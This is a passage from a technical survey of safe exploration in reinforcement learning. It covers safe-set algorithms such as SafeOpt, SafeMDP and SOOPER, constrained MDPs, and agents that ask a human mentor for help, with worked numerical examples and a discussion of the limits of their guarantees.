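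Moldovan and Abbeel tested the method by simulating a rover on a real 2 km by 1 km stretch of Martian terrain. The rover could drive down slopes that it could not climb. They measured its learning by how much its uncertainty about the terrain fell over 15,000 steps.

| Required probability of return | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| none | 3,214 |

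The rover with no safety requirement soon drove into a crater and could not get out. Even the most cautious rover in the table learned more than twice as much. The rover with a requirement of 0.70 learned the most, but it was allowed a 30 per cent chance of being unable to return, and results from one stretch of terrain do not show how often such a rover would be lost. A requirement of 1.0 was impossible to meet. When Moldovan and Abbeel left out the penalty and used only the average environment, a rover with a requirement of 0.98 did no better than one with none.

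The algorithm needs a home state and a belief that links what the agent sees to places it has not visited. If that belief is wrong, the stated probability of return is wrong too. Being able to return also differs from Kosoy's idea of safety. Neither room in the two-door example has an exit, so an agent that must be able to return never opens the good door, even after reading the sign. The requirement also allows damage that doesn't prevent the agent from returning, such as a robot knocking over a vase before it comes home.

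### Using similarity to extend the safe set

A robot often has no list of complete hypotheses from which to infer that an untried action is safe, but it may be able to rely on similar actions having similar results. Yanan Sui and colleagues used this similarity in SafeOpt, their 2015 algorithm for bandits whose arms might be the settings of a robot's controller. Each setting has an unknown performance and an unknown safety value, and the safety value must not fall below a threshold h.

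The agent starts with a safe seed, which is one or more settings that it already knows to be safe. In the original version it also knows a Lipschitz constant L, the fastest rate at which the safety value can change from one setting to another. If measurements show that setting a has a safety value of at least l(a), a setting at distance d from it is certainly safe when

l(a) − L · d ≥ h.

With h = 0 and L = 0.5, a lower bound of 1.0 makes every setting within a distance of 2 safe. The agent can then test a setting at that distance. If the lower bound there is 0.8, the safe set extends by another 1.6. If it is 0.1, the set extends by only 0.2, and the agent is probably close to the limit.

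*Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (Baumann, Kowalczyk and colleagues, 2025) describes a safe setting as worth testing if it might perform better than the best one known so far or might enlarge the safe set. Settings that might enlarge the safe set are called expanders. To find them, the agent replaces the lower bound l(a) in the formula with an upper bound on the safety value and checks whether a result that good would make any new setting safe. It then tests the setting it is most uncertain about from the two groups combined.

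The agent is pessimistic about which settings it may test and optimistic about what a safe test might reveal. Kosoy's rule needs the same division when a sign stands next to the lever, so that the agent is optimistic about reading the sign and pessimistic about pulling the lever.

*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) used a modified SafeOpt to tune the controller of a four-rotor drone. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extended the method to several safety requirements at once, and proved that the safe set must grow after a finite number of tests unless growth is impossible. *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (2021) describes a variant called StageOpt, which enlarges the safe set first and then looks for the best setting.

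*Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) comes closest to Kosoy's scheme. It replaces the Lipschitz constant with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth functions that the agent updates as it takes measurements. The reachable safe set contains the settings that the agent could reach safely under all well-behaved functions of this kind, much as Kosoy's safe set contains the actions that are safe under every hypothesis the agent hasn't ruled out.

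### SafeMDP: getting there and back

A bandit agent can jump from one setting to any other, but a rover has to drive. In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) adapted SafeOpt to MDPs in an algorithm called SafeMDP. The agent knows where each action leads, and the results are not random. It does not know which states are safe. It adds a state to its safe set only if three things are true:

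- Measurements at nearby states show that its safety value is above the threshold.
- The agent can reach it from the current safe set.
- The agent can return from it without passing through a state that might be unsafe.

The agent then travels by the shortest safe path to the expander it is most uncertain about, takes a measurement, and recomputes the set. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent never enters an unsafe state and finds the whole safely reachable region, up to a chosen accuracy, after a finite number of measurements. It needs more measurements when the safety values are less smooth.

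SafeMDP was tested on a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars with a hill too steep to climb and a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. The rover could manage slopes of 30 degrees, and the safety threshold was 25. In 525 rounds, SafeMDP explored over 80 per cent of the safely reachable area. A rover that did not check for a way back got stuck, and one that checked for a way back but ignored steepness drove over the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe action. A rover that made both checks but did not look for expanders stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area.

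These runs did not have the theorem's guarantee, which requires much wider error margins than Turchetta and colleagues used. After 100 measurements, with a permitted failure probability of 5 per cent, the theorem's formula gives a margin of more than 360 standard deviations for each prediction, even if the measurements have provided very little information. The runs used about 1.4, and a normally distributed quantity falls further than that below its mean about 8 per cent of the time. The experiment therefore shows that the method can work with ordinary margins on this terrain, but the theorem covers a much more cautious rover that would have explored far less.

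*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) drops the assumption that an action's result is certain. Its agent keeps a pessimistic safe set and an optimistic one, and requires both the trip out and the trip back to stay safe under random transitions.

### Optimism about reward and pessimism about cost

Another group of algorithms gives the agent a separate signal for harm. In a constrained MDP, each action has a reward and also a cost, such as 1 for every step on which a robot touches an obstacle. A policy counts as safe if its expected total cost in an episode stays within a budget. The agent looks for the safe policy with the highest reward, and must use only safe policies while it learns.

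*DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) estimates reward optimistically and cost pessimistically, so it may treat the same transition both ways. At the start of each episode, the algorithm identifies the environments consistent with its data, as UCRL2 does. It calculates reward using the most favourable of these environments and adds a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. When it checks a policy against the budget, it raises the estimated cost of each action to allow for its uncertainty about that action.

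At first the agent knows too little to certify any policy by itself, so it needs a baseline policy whose expected cost is known and below the budget. For K episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions, its regret is of order

H³ / (C − C_b) · S√(AK),

ignoring logarithmic factors and terms that do not grow with K. C is the budget and C_b is the cost of the baseline. With a budget of 10, the bound is five times as large for a baseline that costs 9 as for one that costs 5, because the agent has less room for tests.

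An earlier algorithm, OptPess-LP, also combined an optimistic bonus with pessimism about cost. When Bura and colleagues implemented it, the agent was so cautious that it followed the baseline for long periods, and its regret kept growing in proportion to time. To fix this, they added the second source of optimism, choosing a favourable environment, which also improves the regret bound by a factor of √S, or 10 for an environment with 100 states.

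A limit on expected cost still allows rare disasters. Suppose that episodes last 100 steps, each step can cost up to 1, and the budget is an expected cost of 1 per episode. A policy that causes no harm in 99 episodes out of 100, and costs 1 on every step of the other, exactly meets the budget. Over 1,000 episodes it would have about ten disasters. Each episode also starts afresh, so the analysis represents lasting harm only through the cost signal.

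*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) applies the same division to robots with continuous movements. The agent learns a probabilistic model of its environment and plans with optimism about the dynamics it is uncertain of and pessimism about the safety constraints. The paper proves that the agent stays safe and finds a nearly optimal policy in finite time. But the agent ignores reward while exploring, so it may perform badly until it has finished exploring.

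### SOOPER

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, an algorithm designed to earn reward while it explores. It starts with a cautious policy already trained in a simulator or on recorded data. The agent uses this prior policy as a fallback and tries to learn a better one.

In the real environment, the agent decides at each step whether it may follow its exploring policy:

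1. It adds up the cost it has incurred so far in the episode.
2. It estimates the further cost of taking the proposed action and then handing control to the prior policy. This estimate includes a penalty for every step on which its model is uncertain.
3. If the sum is below the budget, it takes the proposed action. Otherwise, it takes the action that the prior policy recommends.

Suppose the budget is 5 and the agent has used 2. It is considering a short cut between two obstacles. The model predicts a further cost of 1 and the penalty for uncertainty is 2.5, which makes 5.5, so the agent follows the prior policy around the obstacles. After several more episodes it knows the area better and the penalty has dropped to 1. The total is now 4, and the agent may try the short cut. (The algorithm also discounts later costs, which this example ignores.)

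Between episodes, the agent updates its model and trains the exploring policy in simulation, where mistakes do no harm. A simulated episode ends when the prior policy would take over, and the agent receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of what the prior policy would earn from there. If the agent can earn more by keeping control, it learns to avoid situations that would trigger the takeover.

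The agent also needs a reason to visit places that look unrewarding. The best policy may be one that it cannot yet certify as safe, and certifying it may require data from those places. An optimist that only seeks high reward among certified policies might never collect that data. SOOPER therefore adds two bonuses to the simulated reward, both proportional to the model's uncertainty. One encourages ordinary exploration and shrinks with delay as γᵗ, the usual discount. The other encourages the agent to enlarge the set of safe policies and shrinks more slowly, as √γᵗ, so it gives more weight to uncertainty far ahead. At γ = 0.99, the two factors after 200 steps are 0.13 and 0.37.

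Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, expected cost stays within the budget in every episode and total regret over N episodes is at most of order

Γ^(7/2) · log N · √N.

Γ measures how much the agent could learn about the dynamics from N episodes. Regret per episode goes to zero only if Γ grows more slowly than roughly the seventh root of N, as it does for very smooth dynamics. Unlike the guarantee for ActSafe, this bound includes the reward lost in every episode, including the early ones.

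The proof divides regret into two parts. The first is the loss from the fallback, which would interrupt even the best policy while the agent is still uncertain. Because the best policy is in fact safe, these interruptions matter less as the model improves. The second is the usual loss from not yet having found the best policy in simulation.

This result assumes smooth dynamics with known limits on how fast they change, Gaussian noise that the environment adds to every movement, and an agent that estimates its own uncertainty reliably. The prior policy must also be safe under every environment that the agent considers possible at the start, and from any state it must incur no more cost than the best policy would. This last condition is demanding because the prior policy must cope at least as well as the best policy wherever the best policy goes.

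### How SOOPER performed

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks: steering a robot past hazards to a goal, driving a race car, swinging up a pole on a cart, and getting a humanoid and a two-legged walker to walk. They trained each prior policy under slightly wrong dynamics and then continued training under the true ones, with five random seeds per task. SOOPER stayed within the cost budget in all five tasks and did at least as well as every competing method that stayed within the budget.

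Two of those methods, CRPO and a primal-dual algorithm, do not guarantee safety during learning, so SOOPER was expected to be safer than they were. SAILR is a fairer comparison because it also switches to a backup policy when an action looks dangerous. Wendl and colleagues point out that SAILR's guarantee holds only if these switches become rare, and that it is stated without conditions that would ensure they do.

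SOOPER also trained a real remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. It started with a prior policy from a simulator and ended with roughly twice that policy's reward, averaged over five runs, while staying within the cost budget throughout. It also improved safely on a prior policy trained on 25,000 recorded movements of the real car, about ten minutes of driving.

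Other experiments tested parts of the algorithm separately:

- When simulated episodes no longer ended at the fallback, the agent continued to incur high costs on the cart-pole and race-car tasks, because nothing in its training discouraged it from triggering the prior policy.
- In a task with a smaller goal than the prior policy had trained on, agents that learned a new policy from scratch failed to learn it within 200 episodes. An agent that started from the prior policy but used braking as its fallback stayed safe and learned more slowly than SOOPER.
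- On the cart-pole task, total regret was lowest with a moderate bonus for uncertainty. With no bonus, the agent did not enlarge its set of safe policies enough, and with a large one it spent too long exploring.

The theorem does not fully cover these experiments. In practice, the agent estimates its uncertainty by training several neural networks and measuring how much they disagree, and this estimate may not be reliable. The theorem also prescribes a large penalty. For a discount factor of 0.99, four state variables, noise of 0.1 and the remaining constants set to 1, the formula multiplies the model's uncertainty by 2,970. An agent with that penalty would rarely leave its prior policy. When Wendl and colleagues compared penalties of several sizes in the cart-pole experiments, larger penalties kept costs within the budget more consistently but gave lower reward.

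### How this differs from Kosoy's division

SOOPER's budget resembles the first exact version of Kosoy's rule, which lets an agent lose up to a fixed amount of reward to resolve an uncertainty. The main difference is that constrained algorithms like SOOPER sort uncertainties by whether they concern reward or cost, while Kosoy's rule sorts them by how much reward the agent loses in resolving them. In constrained algorithms, a designer decides in advance what counts as a cost.

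In the lever example, this decision determines whether the agent pulls. If the designer records a bad pull only as low reward, an algorithm such as DOPE is optimistic about it and tries the lever. If the designer also assigns the bad outcome a high enough cost, the agent leaves the lever alone until it has evidence that a pull is safe. This protection requires the designer to foresee the danger, because otherwise the agent has no cost to be pessimistic about.

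### When the starting knowledge is wrong

Every algorithm here relies on an assumption that the agent cannot safely check. If the seed or baseline policy is unsafe, the agent may do harm on its first step. If the assumed smoothness is wrong, settings near the edge of the supposed safe set may be unsafe. In the SafeOpt example, a lower bound of 1.0 and an L of 0.5 led the algorithm to treat every setting within a distance of 2 as safe. If the true rate of change is 1, a setting at that distance could have a safety value of −1, below the threshold of 0. Turchetta and colleagues note that safe exploration is impossible without prior knowledge, for instance if safety can change abruptly between neighbouring states.

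Errors in a learned model are harder to notice. Banerjee and Goan (2026), in *Breaking the Epistemic Trap*, cite work in which learned models wrongly predicted that unfamiliar situations were safe. They also note that a robot that cannot fully observe its own state may be unable to distinguish a fault from a mistake about where it is when it moves unexpectedly. In one of their simulations of a walking robot, hiding some sensor readings reduced performance by 19 per cent and changing the dynamics reduced it by 27 per cent. Doing both reduced it by 77 per cent, more than the 46 per cent sum of the separate reductions.

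Only about 13 per cent of the 120 test configurations showed a clear effect of this kind, and the robot ran an ordinary learning algorithm without a safe set. Still, the result suggests that error margins estimated for one problem at a time can be too small when two problems occur together. SafeMDP and SOOPER both assume that the agent observes its state.

### When the best option lies beyond a gap

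An agent can also miss the best option even when its knowledge is correct. Suppose a robot's controller is safe at settings from 0 to 3 and from 6 to 9, and the robot falls over at any setting in between. The best setting is 8 and the safe seed is 1. SafeOpt finds the best setting between 0 and 3, then stops. Its guarantee still holds, because it covers only the settings that the agent can reach by extending the safe set from its seed.

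*GoSafe* (2021) can sometimes cross such a gap by trying settings outside the safe set and stopping an experiment if the robot reaches the edge of the states it is known to handle safely. This works if trouble develops slowly enough for the robot to recover. The guarantee still covers only the best setting that the robot can reach safely, which may not be the best overall.

SOOPER's theorem gives a stronger guarantee, since it compares the agent with the best safe policy without requiring a chain of small steps from the prior policy. Wendl and colleagues bound the agent's uncertainty about paths it may not follow by comparing them with paths that begin with the prior policy's action. This comparison, which is part of the reason for the stronger guarantee, relies on Gaussian noise in the result of every action, which makes the same next states possible after either action. With less noise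 the comparison becomes weaker, and the penalty in the theorem grows in inverse proportion to the noise.

In the hall with two doors and no sign, waiting reveals nothing about the doors, and neither door resembles anything the agent has tried. The agent can leave only by taking a risk or by learning which door is good from someone who already knows.

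## Asking for help: making expensive uncertainty cheap

Suppose a guard in the hall knows which door leads to the better room, and asking him loses the agent ten units of reward. At γ = 0.999, finding out by asking lowers the agent's value by 0.01, whereas finding out by opening a door at random lowers it by 0.5 on average.

Asking isn't always worthwhile, even when the agent gives up little to ask. At the lever with p = 0.01, the answer is worth only 0.005, so a Bayes-optimal agent wouldn't give up 0.01 for it.

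In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) points out that people who can do a task already know how to avoid its traps. A designer could try to specify this knowledge formally, but Kosoy prefers to let the agent learn it from a person during the task, because human knowledge is often complex and partly intuitive. She takes this setting from Clouse, who called it "ask for help" in 1997.

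### Delegative reinforcement learning

In Kosoy's design, the agent either acts itself on a given step or delegates the step to a mentor, whom she calls the advisor. The mentor's action affects the environment just as the agent's own action would, and the agent observes what she did and what followed. The mentor must be "ε-sane", which means that in every state:

- she never takes an action that is a trap;
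- she has a probability of more than ε of taking an action that is optimal for all values of γ close enough to 1.

An earlier version of the theory required the mentor to choose the optimal action more often than any other. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* requires only that the mentor be sane, and a sane mentor may perform quite badly. For example, no arm in a bandit is a trap, so a mentor who pulls arms at random is sane if ε is small enough, but an agent that always delegated to her would never improve.

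The agent has a list of N hypotheses, each of which describes both the environment and how the mentor behaves in it. It starts by considering them equally likely and then proceeds as follows:

1. Every τ steps, draw a hypothesis from the posterior, as PSRL does, and follow the best policy for it.
2. Before each action, check whether the mentor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, take it. If any hypothesis gives the mentor no chance of taking it, delegate the step.
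3. Update the posterior, using the mentor's choice as evidence if she made one.
4. Discard every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.

The check in step 2 works because the mentor never enters a trap, so any action she might take is safe. Step 4 lets the agent take calculated risks. Without it, a single far-fetched hypothesis could make the agent delegate forever, which is the problem Kosoy left open for the expanding safety envelope.

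Suppose that, at the lever with p = 0.5, the mentor pulls a good lever on 10 per cent of the steps delegated to her and never pulls a bad one. When the agent draws the bad hypothesis, it takes the safe action itself, because the mentor might take that action under either hypothesis. When it draws the good hypothesis, it would pull the lever, but the mentor would never do so under the bad hypothesis, so the agent delegates. If the lever is good, the mentor first pulls it on the tenth delegation on average. If the lever is bad, she keeps taking the safe action, and the odds that the lever is good fall by a tenth each time. With η = 0.001, the agent discards the good hypothesis after 66 delegations.

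The agent thus learns from what the mentor doesn't do, which depends on an accurate model of her behaviour. If she avoids the lever only because she knows nothing about it, she isn't ε-sane when the lever is good, and the agent will wrongly conclude that it is bad.

Kosoy proves that in each of the N environments the agent's regret is at most

C · [N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + A) · (t + 1) · (1 − γ)]^(1/4),

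provided γ is close enough to 1. Here A is the number of actions and C is an unspecified constant. The quantity t is roughly the reward lost in a quasi-trap, averaged over the hypotheses. Regret goes to zero as γ approaches 1, even though the environments may contain traps and nobody resets them. The number of delegations grows roughly as (1 − γ)^(−1/4), so when the horizon becomes 10,000 times as long, the agent delegates only about ten times as often and the regret bound falls to a tenth.

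The bound is informative only at very long horizons. With 10 hypotheses, 3 actions, ε = 0.1, t = 10 and C = 1, the horizon must exceed about 330 million steps before the bound falls below 1, the largest possible regret. Kosoy derives it from a bound on regret averaged over the hypotheses. The averaged bound is N times lower and becomes informative at about 33,000 steps in this example.

Her proof covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions, and the true environment and the mentor's true policy must be among the hypotheses. The designer also has to choose η and τ for a particular γ in advance, so the agent can't improve indefinitely by running longer.

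### Mentee

Cohen, Catt and Hutter showed that an agent that must become optimal in every computable environment will end up destroyed or incapacitated. Their proposed agent, Mentee, works in the same class of environments but aims only to do as well as its mentor. They could not use a check like Kosoy's, because such a check relies on a finite number of states.

Mentee has a prior over environments and another over the policies that its mentor might be following. When it acts for itself, it maximises expected reward under its posterior, without any bonus for exploration. All its deliberate exploration consists of handing control to the mentor, with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn:

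Σ over m ≥ 1, Σ over k < m of [1 / (m²(m + 1))] · min(1, c · I(m,k) / m).

I(m,k) is the information about the environment and the mentor's policy that the agent expected, k steps ago, to gain from letting the mentor act for m steps. The constant c sets how readily the agent defers. The weights in square brackets add up to 1, so the result is a valid probability. For example, if c = 0.1 and the agent now expects 5 bits from a single step of mentoring, the term for m = 1 contributes ½ × 0.5 = 0.25 to the probability of deferring.

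The formula includes longer periods because the agent can learn some facts only after the mentor has been in control for several steps in a row. It includes past expectations because the agent decides again at every step whether to defer. If the probability dropped as soon as a period of mentoring began, the agent would rarely complete one.

Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the probability of deferring goes to zero over time and the value of Mentee's policy becomes at least as high as the mentor's, apart from a difference that also goes to zero. The second result requires a bounded horizon, which ordinary discounting ensures.

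The proof of the first result assumes that the prior has finite entropy, so the agent has only a finite amount to learn. If the probability of deferring kept returning to some fixed level, the agent would expect to gain a fixed amount of information each time, and the total would be infinite. Once the agent has almost nothing left to learn from the mentor, it can accurately predict what following her policy would earn. It can also predict the results of its own policy, because it observes them. If its own policy were worth less, the agent would predict this and switch to hers.

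Cohen and colleagues tested an approximate version of Mentee on a simulated 10-by-10 grid. Each cell had a 20 per cent chance of containing a trap, which gave a reward of −30 forever, and a 20 per cent chance of containing a dispenser, which gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. The dispensers were at least five moves from the start. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee planned six steps ahead with a discount factor of 0.99.

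Over 20 runs, Mentee had a higher average reward than Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq, the three asymptotically optimal agents described earlier, which explored until they fell into traps. Those agents had no mentor, so the comparison mostly shows the value of having one who can locate the traps. Mentee also did better than its mentor, while deferring to her on only 6.7 ± 2.5 per cent of steps. It could learn where a dispenser was and go back, whereas the mentor wandered at random and was as likely to leave a dispenser as to find one.

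Neither theorem guarantees that Mentee survives. Cohen and colleagues say that only its exploration is safe, and that it may still destroy itself while pursuing reward if it generalises badly. Like asymptotic optimality, the comparison with the mentor starts from wherever the agent has ended up, so Mentee satisfies the theorem even after a bad pull of the lever. Kosoy's bound includes the whole loss from such a pull, but it applies to a far smaller class of environments.

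### Generalising from one answer to similar situations

An agent acting in the real world will probably never see exactly the same state twice, so it has to use the mentor's answer in one state to decide what to do in others. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies when this is possible. In its model, μ(s,a) is the probability of avoiding catastrophe on a step when the agent takes action a in state s. The agent tries to maximize the product of these probabilities over all T steps. Even a 99.9 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe on each step leaves only a 37 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 steps.

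The agent never observes μ, because experience shows only whether a catastrophe happened and not how likely it was. It learns solely from the mentor's answers. To make those answers useful elsewhere, Plaut, Zhu and Russell assume local generalization. If m(s) is the action that the mentor would take in state s, then for any two states s and s′,

|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L · ‖s − s′‖,

where ‖s − s′‖ is the distance between them and L is a constant. In words, applying the mentor's answer from a similar state is almost as safe as asking again. If L = 0.1 and the states are 0.02 apart, doing so adds at most 0.002 to the probability of catastrophe.

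The states must be described so that dangerous differences between them are large. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray usually carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, recording only the size would violate the assumption, and a suitable description would have to place the two spots far apart. The agent doesn't need to know L or the description itself, but it must be able to measure how far a new state is from those it has asked about.

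Local generalization alone is not enough. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that if the share of steps on which an agent asks for help shrinks to zero as the number of steps T grows, then in the worst case its probability of causing a catastrophe approaches 1, even when the mentor is perfectly safe. Their proof divides the interval from 0 to 1 into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and nothing the agent learns about one section helps in another. The danger is zero at the edges of a section and greatest in the middle, where it equals L divided by twice the number of sections.

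With a million steps, L = 1, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, the agent asks no questions in at least 9,000 sections. It therefore has to guess on about 900,000 steps and is wrong on about 450,000. Each wrong guess has, on average, only a 0.000025 probability of causing a catastrophe, but together they reduce the agent's chance of avoiding one to about 1 in 77,000. With a million sections, each mistake would be a hundred times less dangerous, and the agent would usually survive. The number of sections must therefore be much larger than the number of questions but much smaller than the number of steps.

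The result concerns the worst case, and the mentor's policy in this example becomes arbitrarily complicated as T grows. An agent can do better if it knows the mentor's policy belongs to a reasonably simple class. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, which for two actions is the largest number of states on which the class allows every combination of choices. The class of policies that brake whenever the distance ahead is below some cutoff has VC dimension 1, because no cutoff makes the driver brake at the longer of two distances but not at the shorter.

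### Asking only in unfamiliar states

Plaut and colleagues turned this into a method for MDPs in the later paper that introduced Heaven or Hell. The agent has a default learner, which tries to predict the mentor's action. On each step it does the following:

1. Observe the state and let the default learner propose an action.
2. Among the earlier states in which the agent asked because it was on unfamiliar ground, consider only those where the mentor chose the proposed action, and find the nearest.
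3. If the nearest is more than a distance r away, or there is none, ask the mentor, take the action she chooses, and record the state and her answer.
4. Otherwise, take the proposed action.

The agent also asks at random on a small share of steps, to give the default learner data. Step 2 ignores states where the mentor took a different action, so a state can be familiar for one action and unfamiliar for another. For example, a car's current state may be close to many states where the mentor braked but far from any where she overtook. The car can then brake without asking, but it must ask before overtaking.

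To show that this leads to high reward, Plaut and colleagues use three reductions, each converting a guarantee for an easier problem into one for a harder problem.

The analysis starts with a learner that receives the correct action after every step, in a setting where no mistake has lasting effects. If the learner makes at most R(T) mistakes in T steps, then it makes at most (T/k) · R(k) mistakes on average when it receives the correct action on only k randomly chosen steps. A suitable learner gives every policy in the class a weight and lowers that weight whenever the policy's action differs from the mentor's.

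The second reduction adds the distance test, so when the agent acts without asking, the mentor has taken the same action in some state within distance r. Local generalization implies that the agent's action is at most Lr more dangerous than the mentor's. The default learner limits the number of mistakes and the distance test limits the danger of each one, so the total additional danger is at most Lr times the number of mistakes. This bound has the same form as UCB1's.

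The last reduction moves from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. It divides the agent's regret into two parts:

- the reward the mentor would earn in the states she reaches, minus what she would earn in the states the agent reaches;
- the reward she would earn in the agent's states, minus what the agent actually earns there.

The agent never observes the probabilities of catastrophe, so it behaves the same way no matter what counts as a catastrophe. Its guarantee therefore holds for every definition that satisfies local generalization, including ones that treat ending up in different states from the mentor as a catastrophe. This keeps the first part small, and the second is small because the agent seldom chooses a different action from the mentor. Total regret is at most T + 1 times the bound on additional danger, so regret per step goes to zero if that bound does.

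When states have n dimensions, Plaut and colleagues set r to T^(−1/(n+1)). Both regret and the number of questions then grow at most as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

apart from logarithmic factors and constants that depend on L, the complexity of the policy class, how far apart the states are, and how unpredictably they arrive. For a million steps, this expression has the following values.

| Dimensions | Exponent | Value for a million steps |
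|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 32,000 |
| 2 | 5/6 | 100,000 |
| 5 | 11/12 | 316,000 |
| 10 | 21/22 | 534,000 |

Ignoring constant factors, the agent asks on about 3 per cent of steps in one dimension and on more than half in ten dimensions, where the share would fall to 1 per cent only after 10⁴⁴ steps. The agent has to cover the whole state space with its questions, which takes far more questions as the number of dimensions grows. Plaut and colleagues call their bounds "only barely sublinear" when there are many dimensions. They suggest that a dataset of the mentor's past decisions could replace many of the questions.

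The 2024 algorithm had a weaker bound on the number of questions, about 100,000 for a million steps in one dimension. But its bound on the additional danger shrank faster, as T^(−1/3) rather than T^(−1/4). At a million steps, that is 0.01 rather than about 0.03, ignoring constant factors.

Unlike Mentee's guarantee, this one compares the agent and the mentor from the same starting point. If the mentor goes to heaven and the agent goes to hell, the agent's regret is almost T. Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first such result for infinitely many states with irreversible dynamics. But their agent only imitates the mentor, so the theorem doesn't imply that it will surpass her. Kosoy's agent approaches the best possible reward even with a mediocre mentor, as long as she is sane. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm is also impractical as it stands, because the agent has to construct a list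 of policies that approximates the entire class.

### When the mentor is wrong

All three designs depend heavily on the mentor's safety. Suppose the mentor at a bad lever has a 0.1 per cent chance of pulling it on each delegated step. Over the 66 delegations in the earlier example, she has about a 6 per cent chance of pulling it at least once. An agent that regards whatever she does as safe may also repeat her mistake wherever it applies her answer, long after she has stopped watching.

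Plaut, Zhu and Russell reply that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if nobody can fill the role, it may be better not to build the application. They add that their bounds limit how fast the agent's risk can move away from the mentor's, which is useful even if the mentor will eventually fail. For Cohen and colleagues, the right mentor depends on what one fears most. The mentor might be a pilot if the task is flying, or an existing program that people trust to be safe but not to perform well.

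A mentor can act safely without being able to recognise danger. Cohen and colleagues point out that a person may avoid a disastrous sequence of actions only because it is too complicated to occur to her. If the agent proposed that sequence, she might approve it. They therefore have the mentor choose the action rather than veto the agent's proposals, although they consider a veto better when she can reliably spot risky actions.

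Letting the mentor choose the action doesn't help if the agent has reached a state where she has no experience. A surgeon who operates safely when she begins the operation herself may not know how to finish one that a machine began differently. Kosoy's definition requires the mentor to be sane in every state, including those that only the agent's unusual behaviour could lead to.

### When the agent fails to ask

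An agent asks for help only if it realises that it doesn't know what to do. Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent measures distances between states perfectly. They compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and acknowledge that building one is a major open problem. If an agent meets 10,000 unfamiliar states and its detector misses 1 per cent of them, it acts without help in 100 states where local generalization puts no useful limit on the danger.

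The Bayesian designs avoid measuring distances but depend on their hypotheses. Kosoy's agent delegates when its remaining hypotheses disagree about what the mentor might do, so it won't ask if they all wrongly treat an action as safe. Mentee defers less when it expects to learn less, and it expects to learn very little when it is confident, even if it is wrong. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent also asks when its worst case is too bad, but only if one of its hypotheses predicts a bad outcome.

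### When help comes too late

All three designs assume that the mentor responds within the same step. Plaut and colleagues give the examples of a surgeon who watches over an AI surgeon and a backup driver in an autonomous car. A surgeon can often pause, but a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 90 metres if the driver needs three seconds to take over, and by then it may be in a different state from the one it asked about. The agent driving the car would have to ask while waiting is still safe, but the theorems don't require it to plan ahead for this.

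Help can also be valuable after a mistake. Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, consider robots that get into states they can't leave by themselves, for instance when an arm pushes an object off the table. Their algorithm learns to detect and avoid such states, so the robot calls a person only when it needs one. Someone who puts the object back turns a trap into a quasi-trap, but no one can reverse a patient's death.

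Mentors also have limited time. If each question takes half a minute, answering 32,000 of them takes about 267 hours. Plaut and colleagues count questions separately from regret because they see no clear way to decide how much reward a question is worth. An agent that followed Kosoy's rule would need such a figure to weigh asking against other ways of resolving its uncertainty.

### Caution without a mentor

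In a later paper, *Learning When Not to Learn*, one of the same researchers drops the mentor, noting that a capable one can be costly or impractical at scale (Plaut, 2025). His agent already has a policy for some task. For each new input, it either runs that policy or abstains, which always gives a reward of 0. The reward for running the policy has an upper limit but no lower limit.

The agent learns about an input only by committing itself, so it faces the problem of the lever repeatedly. Plaut assumes that the average reward changes gradually from one input to another. The agent chooses a trusted region of inputs, abstains outside it, and runs the policy inside it unless its data already show that doing so is harmful. It is therefore fairly optimistic about familiar inputs, where the limit on how fast rewards can change also limits how bad a mistake can be, and pessimistic about the rest.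 This is close to the division Kosoy proposed, with distance from familiar inputs as the measure of how much harm finding out could do.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (AISTATS 2026) proves that regret per step goes to zero if inputs arrive independently from a fixed distribution. The bound worsens exponentially with the number of dimensions, so it is informative mainly when there are few. Plaut also proves that no agent can drive regret per step to zero if every input is far from anything familiar, because the agent then has no safe place to start exploring.

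## How close the rule comes to Bayes-optimality

Plaut's agent receives 0 whenever it abstains, so its caution loses some reward. Whether it loses too much depends on what the best policy could have earned with the same information. In *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023) define Bayes-optimal regret as the expected reward a policy loses compared with the Bayes-optimal policy for the same prior. Bayesian regret is usually larger because it also includes what the Bayes-optimal policy loses by not knowing the true environment.

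When p = 0.9 and no test is available, an agent that never pulls the lever has a Bayesian regret of 0.45. The Bayes-optimal agent pulls it and has a Bayesian regret of 0.05, so the cautious agent's Bayes-optimal regret is the difference, 0.40. When p = 0.01, never pulling is Bayes-optimal, so the cautious agent's Bayes-optimal regret is zero.

Kosoy conjectures that her rule may be a good enough approximation, which would mean that its Bayes-optimal regret is acceptably small. She gave no worked example, and no published paper appears to give one. The calculations below that involve levers and tests are therefore original, but they are simple enough to check by hand.

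### The lever with a test

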